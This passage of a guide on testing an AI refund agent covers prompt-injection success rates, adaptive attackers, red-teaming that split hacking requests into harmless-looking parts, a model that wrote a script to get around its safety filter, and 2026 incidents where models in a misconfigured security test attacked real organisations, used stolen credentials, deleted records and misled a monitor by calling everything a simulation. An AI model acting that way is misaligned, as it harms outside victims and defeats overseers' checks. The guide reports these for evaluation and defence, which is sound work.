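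According to OpenAI figures reported by Cross, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks, which arrive in the user's own message, but only 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, which arrive in content that the agent reads. So it failed nearly 300 times as often on indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for an earlier model. The fraudster's delivery note is an indirect attack, so the 97.13 per cent figure is the relevant one for the shop.

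All these rates depend on the attacker's skill. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its failures. Anthropic reports how often two versions of it succeeded in the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The last column adds *probes*, which inspect the text a tool returns before the model acts on it:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
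|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much less safe against the stronger one, although neither model had changed. Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against every model.

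Anthropic regards this as a stress test. The attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, which a real attacker couldn't do, and 200 attempts might well attract attention, so it is fair not to treat 57 per cent as a forecast. But the shop's fraudster can open an account and practise on the real agent, which leaves the shop more exposed than a company whose attackers never see the system.

The results for Fable 5.1 also mostly reflect the behaviour of another model, Opus 4.8, which gave 95 per cent of the valid responses in the tests with the earlier attacker. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself in those tests, and none of the attacks on them succeeded. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking.

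### Load, cost and recovery

A load test sends the agent more and more simultaneous conversations and records how many fail and how long customers wait. The envelope allows 200 at once, so the tester might try 50, 100, 200, 300 and 600. The average wait can be short even when some customers wait several minutes, so the tester should also report the time within which 95 per cent of replies arrive.

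The number of open conversations equals the number that start each minute multiplied by their average length in minutes. If 33 customers a minute start conversations that last six minutes, about 200 are open at once. If the agent slows down and conversations take nine minutes, the same arrival rate means about 300 are open, which slows the agent further. The tester should keep customers arriving at a steady rate, because a test that starts a new conversation only when an old one ends can't reproduce this kind of collapse.

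The tester also looks for requests that cost far more than usual to answer, and divides the cost of the most expensive one found by the cost of a typical one. In the earlier example, the messages cost 50p and 2p, a ratio of 25. If the shop limits each conversation to 5p, the 500 attempts in the threat model cost at most £25 instead of £250. The tester should try both planted text and long messages from the customer.

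A spending limit needs its own test because it may take effect too late or block the wrong users. If the billing software updates once an hour, a user can send 200 costly messages and spend £100 before the limit takes effect. The tester uses up one test account's allowance and checks that the agent stops serving that account, keeps serving everyone else and alerts staff.

Security controls can also stop working. Anthropic's coding agent has a filter that blocks dangerous actions. When this filter went down during internal use, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote and saved a script for getting around future outages. Anthropic says such behaviour is rare, appearing in less than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. The shop's tester should switch off each control in turn, including the check on staff approval, and confirm that payments stop until it is back on.

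For the recovery test, staff rebuild the service on spare computers from backups alone, with a clock running from the moment of failure. They need the order database, the prompt, the policy documents, the software settings and new passwords. If they tuned the model, they need its weights too. A drill might go like this:

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Staff notice the failure | 25 minutes |
| They find the right backup and the people with access | 40 minutes |
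| They restore the database | 95 minutes |
| They restore the agent and its settings | 30 minutes |
| They reconcile payments and rerun test requests | 35 minutes |

The total is 3 hours 45 minutes, just within the four-hour threshold. Copying the database took less than half of that time, so a supplier who promises to "restore data in 95 minutes" isn't promising that the shop will reopen by then.

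The age of the backup matters as much as how quickly it can be restored. If the shop copies its database at midnight and the system fails at 6 p.m., the backup lacks 18 hours of refunds. An agent working from it might pay them all again. Staff have to add the missing refunds from the payment company's records, and the tester should then confirm that each one appears exactly once.

One successful drill is weak evidence that later recoveries will finish in time. Even if five drills all finish in time, the zero-failure rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that at least 55 per cent of recoveries would. Few shops can run more drills than that, so drills are mainly useful for finding problems such as a missing password or a backup that won't open. The shop should also rehearse losing a rented model by connecting the agent to a substitute and repeating the reliability test, because a backup can't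 restore a model that the supplier has withdrawn.

### What a clean result means

If 100 attacks all fail, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 3 per cent. This may sound reassuring, but a success rate of only 1 per cent gives an attacker a 63 per cent chance over 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker in the shop's threat model has 500:

| Attacks in the test, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at that rate |
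|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 26% |
| 29,200 | 0.01% | 5% |

The shop's threshold requires that none of 500 attack attempts succeed. Attempts against an agent that passes could still succeed 0.6 per cent of the time, which would give the next attacker with 500 attempts a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold is useful for rejecting bad agents, but passing it doesn't show that a successful attack is unlikely. To show that by testing alone, the shop would need about 58 times as many attempts.

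These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they usually aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an older model of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after 10 and 63 per cent after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been 38 and 99 per cent. Evidently, attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. An attacker who can choose among scenarios will look for the weak ones, so the shop should report the share of scenarios with at least one success as well as the share of attempts that succeed.

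Finding no successful attacks is also weaker evidence when the attempts are related. With its strongest protection on, Fable 5.1 withstood every attack in 110 browser scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.3 per cent. But the ten attempts at each scenario have much in common, and counting only the 110 scenarios gives a limit of 2.7 per cent. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, which Anthropic had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7.

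No formula can account for attacks that nobody tried. VentureBeat reported that in an independent test of GPT-5.2, attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time at first and 78.5 per cent over longer conversations. A tester who sent only single messages could have sent thousands without discovering the higher rate. PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to include a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, every other known benchmark would have found no successful attack on that model.

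OpenAI makes a similar point about its alignment tests, which look for harmful behaviour by the model itself. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company notes that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The shop therefore still needs its £100 limit, however many attacks have failed.

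### Suites, red teams and reward programmes

The shop can buy attacks on its own system in three forms. An *automated suite* runs attacks from a list or generates them with another model. An *expert red team* is a small group paid to break the system. A *reward programme*, often called a bug bounty, pays outsiders for each flaw they report.

| Method | Finds well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated suite | Known attacks, rare successes, and weaknesses that return after an update | New kinds of attack, and harm that its script doesn't check for |
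| Expert red team | Flaws that combine several steps, accounts or components | Rare failures that need thousands of attempts |
| Reward programme | Unusual ideas from many different people | Anything that pays too little, or that the rules forbid people to try |

Automated suites can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed list takes little effort to rerun after each change, and the shop should add any newly found flaw to it. An adaptive suite is harder to pass. In the version of AgentDojo that Meta used, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote each attack until it worked, up to six times. NIST is developing Dioptra, a testbed for assessing weaknesses in AI models and how well defences work. None of these can reveal that the shop's refund software and its loyalty scheme both pay for the same return unless somebody includes the loyalty scheme in the test.

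People are better at finding such combinations. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours to try to make Fable 5.1 help with hacking. It never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, its staff split the job into parts that each looked harmless, and in four of those sessions they got a working attack with help from a weaker model. A script that graded each of Fable 5.1's answers separately would have found nothing wrong. In the shop, a fraudster could similarly get a harmless-looking note from one conversation and use it as evidence in the next.

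An expert team tests what its members find interesting, so it may overlook things like backups. A checklist helps prevent this. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has published one for AI in finance. It has almost 100 criteria, each with suitable testing methods and possible tools, according to *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a summary by the consultancy d-fine. The shop's agent pays out money, so it has some of the same problems as a bank's AI.

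Reward programmes bring in more people than any shop could hire, but nobody knows how hard those people tried. If the shop receives no reports in a year, the agent may be secure, or the £50 reward may have been too small to attract anyone. Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts, which a reward programme rarely provides. A competition on a copy of the system is better for this because the organiser can record every attempt. The shop would also have to say what participants may do, since it can't invite strangers to flood its website or look up real customers.

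Two independent searches give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose the red team finds 12 flaws and the reward programme finds 10, with 4 in common. The programme found 4 of the team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 30. The shop knows of 18, so about 12 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate is likely to be too low, because both searches tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the very difficult ones.

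## Combining the results into one decision

The shop now has separate results for reliability, robustness and security, and must decide whether the refund agent may serve customers. Averaging the results could hide a serious weakness. Suppose the agent gets 96 per cent of ordinary requests and 90 per cent of paraphrased ones right, and resists 98.4 per cent of attacks. A rival scores 99, 99 and 86.4 per cent on the same measures. Both average 94.8 per cent, but a fraudster making 500 attempts would succeed 8 times against the shop's agent and 68 times against the rival.

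Weighting the scores doesn't solve the problem, because the weight for security would have to reflect how often people attack the agent, which depends partly on how vulnerable it is. Fraudsters may ignore it for months, then make hundreds of attempts in a week after somebody posts a trick that works.

The agent should have to meet every threshold, so that a high score for one property can't make up for a low score for another. Poretschkin and colleagues also keep the properties apart for most of an assessment. Their assessor judges each risk area, then summarises each dimension of trustworthiness, and only then considers the dimensions together.

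### A written case for the refund agent

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a *reliability case* before giving a system more autonomy. It states what the system is for, where it is meant to work, what counts as a failure, how testers measured it, how staff will monitor it, what the limits of the evidence are, and what would make that evidence out of date. In their self-driving car example, they warn against pooling collisions with disengagements and note that the monthly totals hide differences between vehicles.

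The shop can extend the same format to all its thresholds. Its test of 400 requests was inconclusive, so suppose it has since tested 3,500 fresh ones:

| Threshold | Evidence | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of in-scope requests correct | 3,360 of 3,500 correct (96%), interval 95.3 to 96.6% | Pass | Only about 175 were damage claims |
| Fall of at most 3 points when paraphrased | Fall of 6 points, interval 3.1 to 8.9 | Fail | One set of paraphrases |
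| Fall of at most 3 points under each of the other five changes | Falls of 1 point or less, all intervals below 3 | Pass | Covers only the listed changes |
| At least 90% of out-of-scope requests handed over | 133 of 140 (95%), interval 90.0 to 97.6% | Pass, narrowly | Testers wrote most of the requests |
| No unauthorised refund or disclosure in 500 attempts | 8 unauthorised refunds | Fail | Covers only the attacker in the threat model |
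| Service and records restored within four hours | 3 hours 45 minutes | Pass | One drill |

The agent isn't ready, because it missed the threshold in two of the six rows. An inconclusive result would also have kept it out of service, since the shop requires evidence that the agent meets each threshold.

Each row should have a supporting argument that a sceptic can check. For example, the shop claims that version 14 of the agent handles at least 95 per cent of in-scope requests correctly. The evidence is a random sample of 3,500 requests that nobody had used for tuning, with an answer key that two people checked. The claim holds only while damage claims make up 2 to 10 per cent of requests and nobody changes the agent. A sceptic can question the sampling, the answer key or the conditions, which is impossible if the supplier provides only a grade.

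### A filter that fixes security and breaks reliability

Suppose the supplier fixes the paraphrasing problem, so that rewording lowers the score by 1 point instead of 6. It also adds a filter that reads every message and delivery note and blocks anything that looks like a planted instruction. The filter stops most attacks. The tester then designs 500 new attacks with knowledge of the filter, and none succeeds.

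The filter also blocks 2 per cent of valid requests. The agent handles 96 per cent of the rest correctly, so its overall success rate is 0.96 × 0.98, or about 94.1 per cent. On 3,500 requests, the interval would run from 93.3 to 94.8 per cent, which is a clear failure.

The multiplication assumes that the filter blocks easy and difficult requests equally often. If it mostly blocked confusing messages that the agent would have got wrong anyway, it would lower the success rate by less. But to keep the success rate at 95 per cent, at least half of the blocked requests would have to be of that kind.

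The filter could also undo the robustness fix. Suppose it blocks 5 per cent of paraphrased requests because they look unusual. The share of paraphrased requests the agent gets right would drop from 95 to 90.3 per cent, and the fall caused by paraphrasing would grow from 1 point to 3.8 points. The agent would then fail on both reliability and robustness because of a security measure.

The shop has several ways out:

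- **Make the filter less strict.** An agent that is right 96 per cent of the time can afford to lose about 1 per cent of valid requests. To demonstrate a pass with 3,500 cases, the loss would have to be nearer 0.3 per cent. A less strict filter may miss more attacks, so the tester has to repeat the 500 attempts.
- **Improve the agent.** With the same filter, it would need to get about 97 per cent right on its own to reach the threshold, and about 97.7 per cent to demonstrate it with 3,500 cases.
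- **Lower the reliability threshold.** Even 94 per cent would be too high, because the lower end of the interval is 93.3. A threshold of 93 per cent would allow 700 failures a month instead of 500, and staff would need about 117 hours to fix them instead of 83.
- **Do without the filter.** It causes about 192 additional failures a month. If each is a needless handover costing £1.50, the total is £288, so the filter saves money if it prevents at least three £100 frauds a month. But this sum leaves out disclosures.
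- **Put the check in the refund tool.** Software could refuse to pay unless the warehouse has recorded a return or staff have approved the refund in the proper field.

The shop may have good reasons to lower a threshold, but it set the threshold before testing to avoid being swayed by the results. The manager who will have to find the extra 34 hours of staff time should decide whether to lower it and record the reason. Reclassifying blocked requests as justified handovers would be worse, because it would raise the score without helping any customers.

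The check in the refund tool is probably the best choice. If all eight successful attacks obtained money for goods that nobody had returned, the check would have stopped them all, however persuasive the delivery note. But some valid refunds don't involve a return. For example, the shop wouldn't want a broken mug sent back, so staff would have to approve that refund. The shop should add this restriction to the envelope and report how many requests the agent no longer completes by itself.

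It could also launch part of the service. Pan and colleagues advise limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and holding back irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real use. The agent could start tracking orders now and propose refunds for staff to approve.

### Conflicts that researchers have measured

Some real results are worse than the filter example. In the *AutoDojo* tests described earlier, a filter against planted instructions cut an agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by more than a third.

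Defences can also weaken each other. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six ways of defending image classifiers against altered pictures. These defences could make membership inference easier, multiplying the attacker's advantage over guessing by up to 4.5. If guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, an increase of that size would raise an attacker's accuracy from 54 to 68 per cent.

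This is probably because adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer for each training picture and for many slightly altered copies of it. The model may then fit those pictures much more closely than new ones, and membership inference exploits that difference. More training data should reduce the problem. The 2019 experiments used image classifiers much smaller than today's models, so the figure of 4.5 is a poor guide to a language model bought in 2026. A buyer who is offered a defended model should run the membership test on both the defended and undefended versions.

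Sometimes a conflict turns out to be smaller than developers thought. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic describes choosing between two versions of its model Claude Mythos 5. The company trained one version partly on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting around the obstacle. Staff worried that these tasks made the model lazy. The other version's training left out these tasks and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Employees found this version much more usable. It did slightly worse on conduct tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so the company released it.

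Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out those tasks. Later experiments suggested that they weren't particularly responsible for the laziness, and that a wider set of such tasks substantially improved the model's behavior. The company had treated a small drop in the safety results as noise, although the tests weren't precise enough to rule out a real decline. The shop would make the same mistake if it recorded an inconclusive result as a pass because customers liked the new version.

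### Four incidents in Anthropic's security tests

Claude Mythos 5 was also involved in the most worrying of four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. In each, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test built by the same outside partner. The model had to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models entered the systems of real organisations.

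Anthropic described three of the incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found the fourth in August, among transcripts that its original search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

The models behaved differently. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional one. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. It kept describing its surroundings as a simulation.

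Pan and colleagues classify incidents of this kind as reliability failures because the tests departed from their specified conditions. This makes most sense if the "system" includes the test environment, which failed to keep the model away from real targets. The remedies are isolated test computers, network access blocked by default, a list of permitted targets and a switch that stops the test. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

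For the model alone, robustness is a better description. The test designers intended it to work in a simulation without internet access, and it should have failed safely when the conditions turned out to be different. The remedy is to test models in environments that are misconfigured in this way. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since built one and run it 150 times with each of several models:

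| Model | Runs with at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the newer models could easily be due to chance. The rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. These models were also right when they concluded that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to predict what they would do to real systems.

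The organisations whose systems the models entered had a security failure, regardless of what the models believed. They all lost confidentiality, and one also lost integrity because Opus 4.7 deleted some of the organisation's records. They need to fix the weaknesses and replace the stolen credentials. The developer can add filters and monitoring. Anthropic found that filters in its released products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but testers normally switch those filters off for cybersecurity tests.

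Under the working rule, a failure is a security matter if someone chose the input to cause harm. In these incidents, a model chose what to send to the victims, and did so to complete an exercise. The rule assumes a human attacker, so it doesn't settle whether these incidents are security matters. The term "control incident", as defined by NIST, NSA and CISA, fits better because it doesn't require an attacker.

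### The model's own conduct

All these remedies could succeed without changing how the model behaves when it finds an opening. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions without the earlier conversation, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm but usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to the model's recklessness in pursuing its task and to biased reasoning,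 meaning that it interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Looking only at what happened in one incident can also make a model seem safer than it is. The internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

Pan and colleagues trace the incidents to failures at four levels, one of which is conduct. The model found a way out, carried on when it should have stopped and took actions that nobody had authorised, and the people running the test didn't supervise it well enough. Pan and colleagues warn against treating an agent as a moral subject or relying on its good behaviour as a control. They want its permissions enforced by software that it can't override.

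They are right that the shop shouldn't rely on the agent's good behaviour to protect its money. But permissions can contain mistakes, such as the open internet connection, so the shop also needs to know what the agent does when a control is missing. The tester could leave an invented staff password in an order record and ask for a refund that the agent can't complete without it. The agent fails if it uses the password in any run.

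The tester should grade the agent's actions, not its explanation of them. In the incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

### When old evidence expires

Test results go out of date when the system changes, so the shop's written case should list what to repeat after each kind of change:

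| Change | Results that expire |
|---|---|
| New model version, substitute model or reasoning setting | All except recovery, unless the change affects how staff restore the service |
| Edited prompt or new filter | Reliability, robustness, out-of-scope requests and attacks |
| New tool, or an old tool with new permissions or field names | Tool faults, disclosure, attacks, and reliability on requests that use the tool |
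| New refund policy | The answer key and all results for requests that the new rules affect |
| New training data | All results for the model's behaviour, plus tests for memorised and poisoned data |
| Different mix of customers or requests | The overall success rate, but not necessarily the rate for each kind of request |
| A better published attack | Attack results |
| New database or backup software | Recovery, and tests of the order lookup |

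A small edit can require a large test. Suppose somebody changes one line of the prompt and runs the old and new versions on the same 400 requests. Five answers get worse and five get better. The estimated change is zero, but the interval runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 1.5. The agent was only 1 point above its threshold before the edit, so the test hasn't shown that the new version still meets the threshold.

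Small losses can also add up. If each of 12 monthly edits lowers the agent's success rate by 0.2 percentage points, the rate will fall from 96 to 93.6 per cent in a year, although no single comparison is likely to detect the decline. The shop should therefore repeat the full test on fresh requests from time to time, even if the edits are minor.

Some systems change without anybody editing them. Pan and colleagues propose giving a version number to every lasting change a system makes to itself, testing it independently, and comparing the failure rates before and after. Testing every note separately would be impractical for a refund agent that writes notes about customers. The tester could instead run the agent with no notes and with a typical month of notes, and check that the results are the same.

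Waiting a week to fully retest an urgent security fix leaves customers exposed. The shop can install the fix immediately and require staff to approve every refund until the tests are finished.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties that cover similar questions, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products such as medical devices, and many systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit. The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, but an AI system that the shop used to decide which customers in France could buy a sofa on credit probably would be.

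The law requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. According to European Commission's *Article 15*, the text on the Commission's website, the main requirements are:

- **Accuracy:** The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the measures used to calculate it.
- **Robustness:** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its dealings with people and other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans can help. If the system keeps learning in service, its developers must also deal with the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs.
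- **Cybersecurity:** The system must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its defences must cover poisoned data and models, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no pass marks. It requires developers to state accuracy figures in the instructions, but not figures for robustness or cybersecurity. A buyer who wants to know how many attacks a system withstood should therefore ask for that figure in the contract.

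Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret robustness as protection against unintentional causes and cybersecurity as protection against deliberate ones. The working rule used for the refund agent is similar. But they point out that the EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both kinds of cause, and that a certificate under it can count as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. A server crash during a busy sale could therefore be a cybersecurity matter under the Cybersecurity Act and a robustness matter under the AI Act.

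They also note that the AI Act doesn't define "consistently" or "lifecycle". Consistent performance could mean giving the same customer the same answer five times, or having the same failure rate every month for three years. These require different tests, and a system could pass either one and fail the other. The duties also apply to whole systems, while most robustness research tests models. A model's good score on altered pictures isn't enough to show that the product containing it complies.

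Article 15 also fits the Anthropic incidents imperfectly. Its cybersecurity paragraph covers attacks on the system by outsiders, but in those incidents the system was the attacker and outsiders were the targets. A regulator might call the model's behaviour a "fault" under the robustness paragraph, but the text doesn't make clear whether the term applies.

### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

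According to National Law Review, the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk AI systems in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* now lists two starting dates for the article: 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

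Modulos, which sells AI governance software, explains that systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Suppliers therefore must track design changes for legal as well as technical reasons, since a major redesign could bring an exempt system under Article 15.

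Technical standards are supposed to turn the article's general duties into specific requirements. If the Commission accepts a standard as "harmonised", a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. The Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. The main ones are at different stages:

| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded status |
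|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026; in force as a harmonised standard from 14 October |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft; public comments closed on 15 July 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes the quality-management standard as the first published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard in October. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a company could have excellent procedures for approving and recording tests and still sell an agent that fails those tests.

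The cybersecurity draft is more directly relevant. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, which summarizes the draft's scope, lists the same kinds of attack as Article 15 and says the draft will provide objective criteria for judging technical solutions. DIN, the German standards institute, gives the publication and comment dates in its entry for the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed only three parts of the EN 18229 series, on logging, transparency and human oversight. DIN's project pages, *AI trustworthiness framework* for robustness and a matching page for accuracy, show that these two topics were added in August. The standards bodies have about 16 months from then until December 2027 to write the documents, consult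 on them and get them approved.

Article 15 will apply whether or not the standards are ready, so providers can't safely wait for them. Until then, providers have to choose their own thresholds and be able to explain why they are appropriate. International standards such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on robustness can help with the methods, but following one doesn't by itself create a legal presumption that the system complies.
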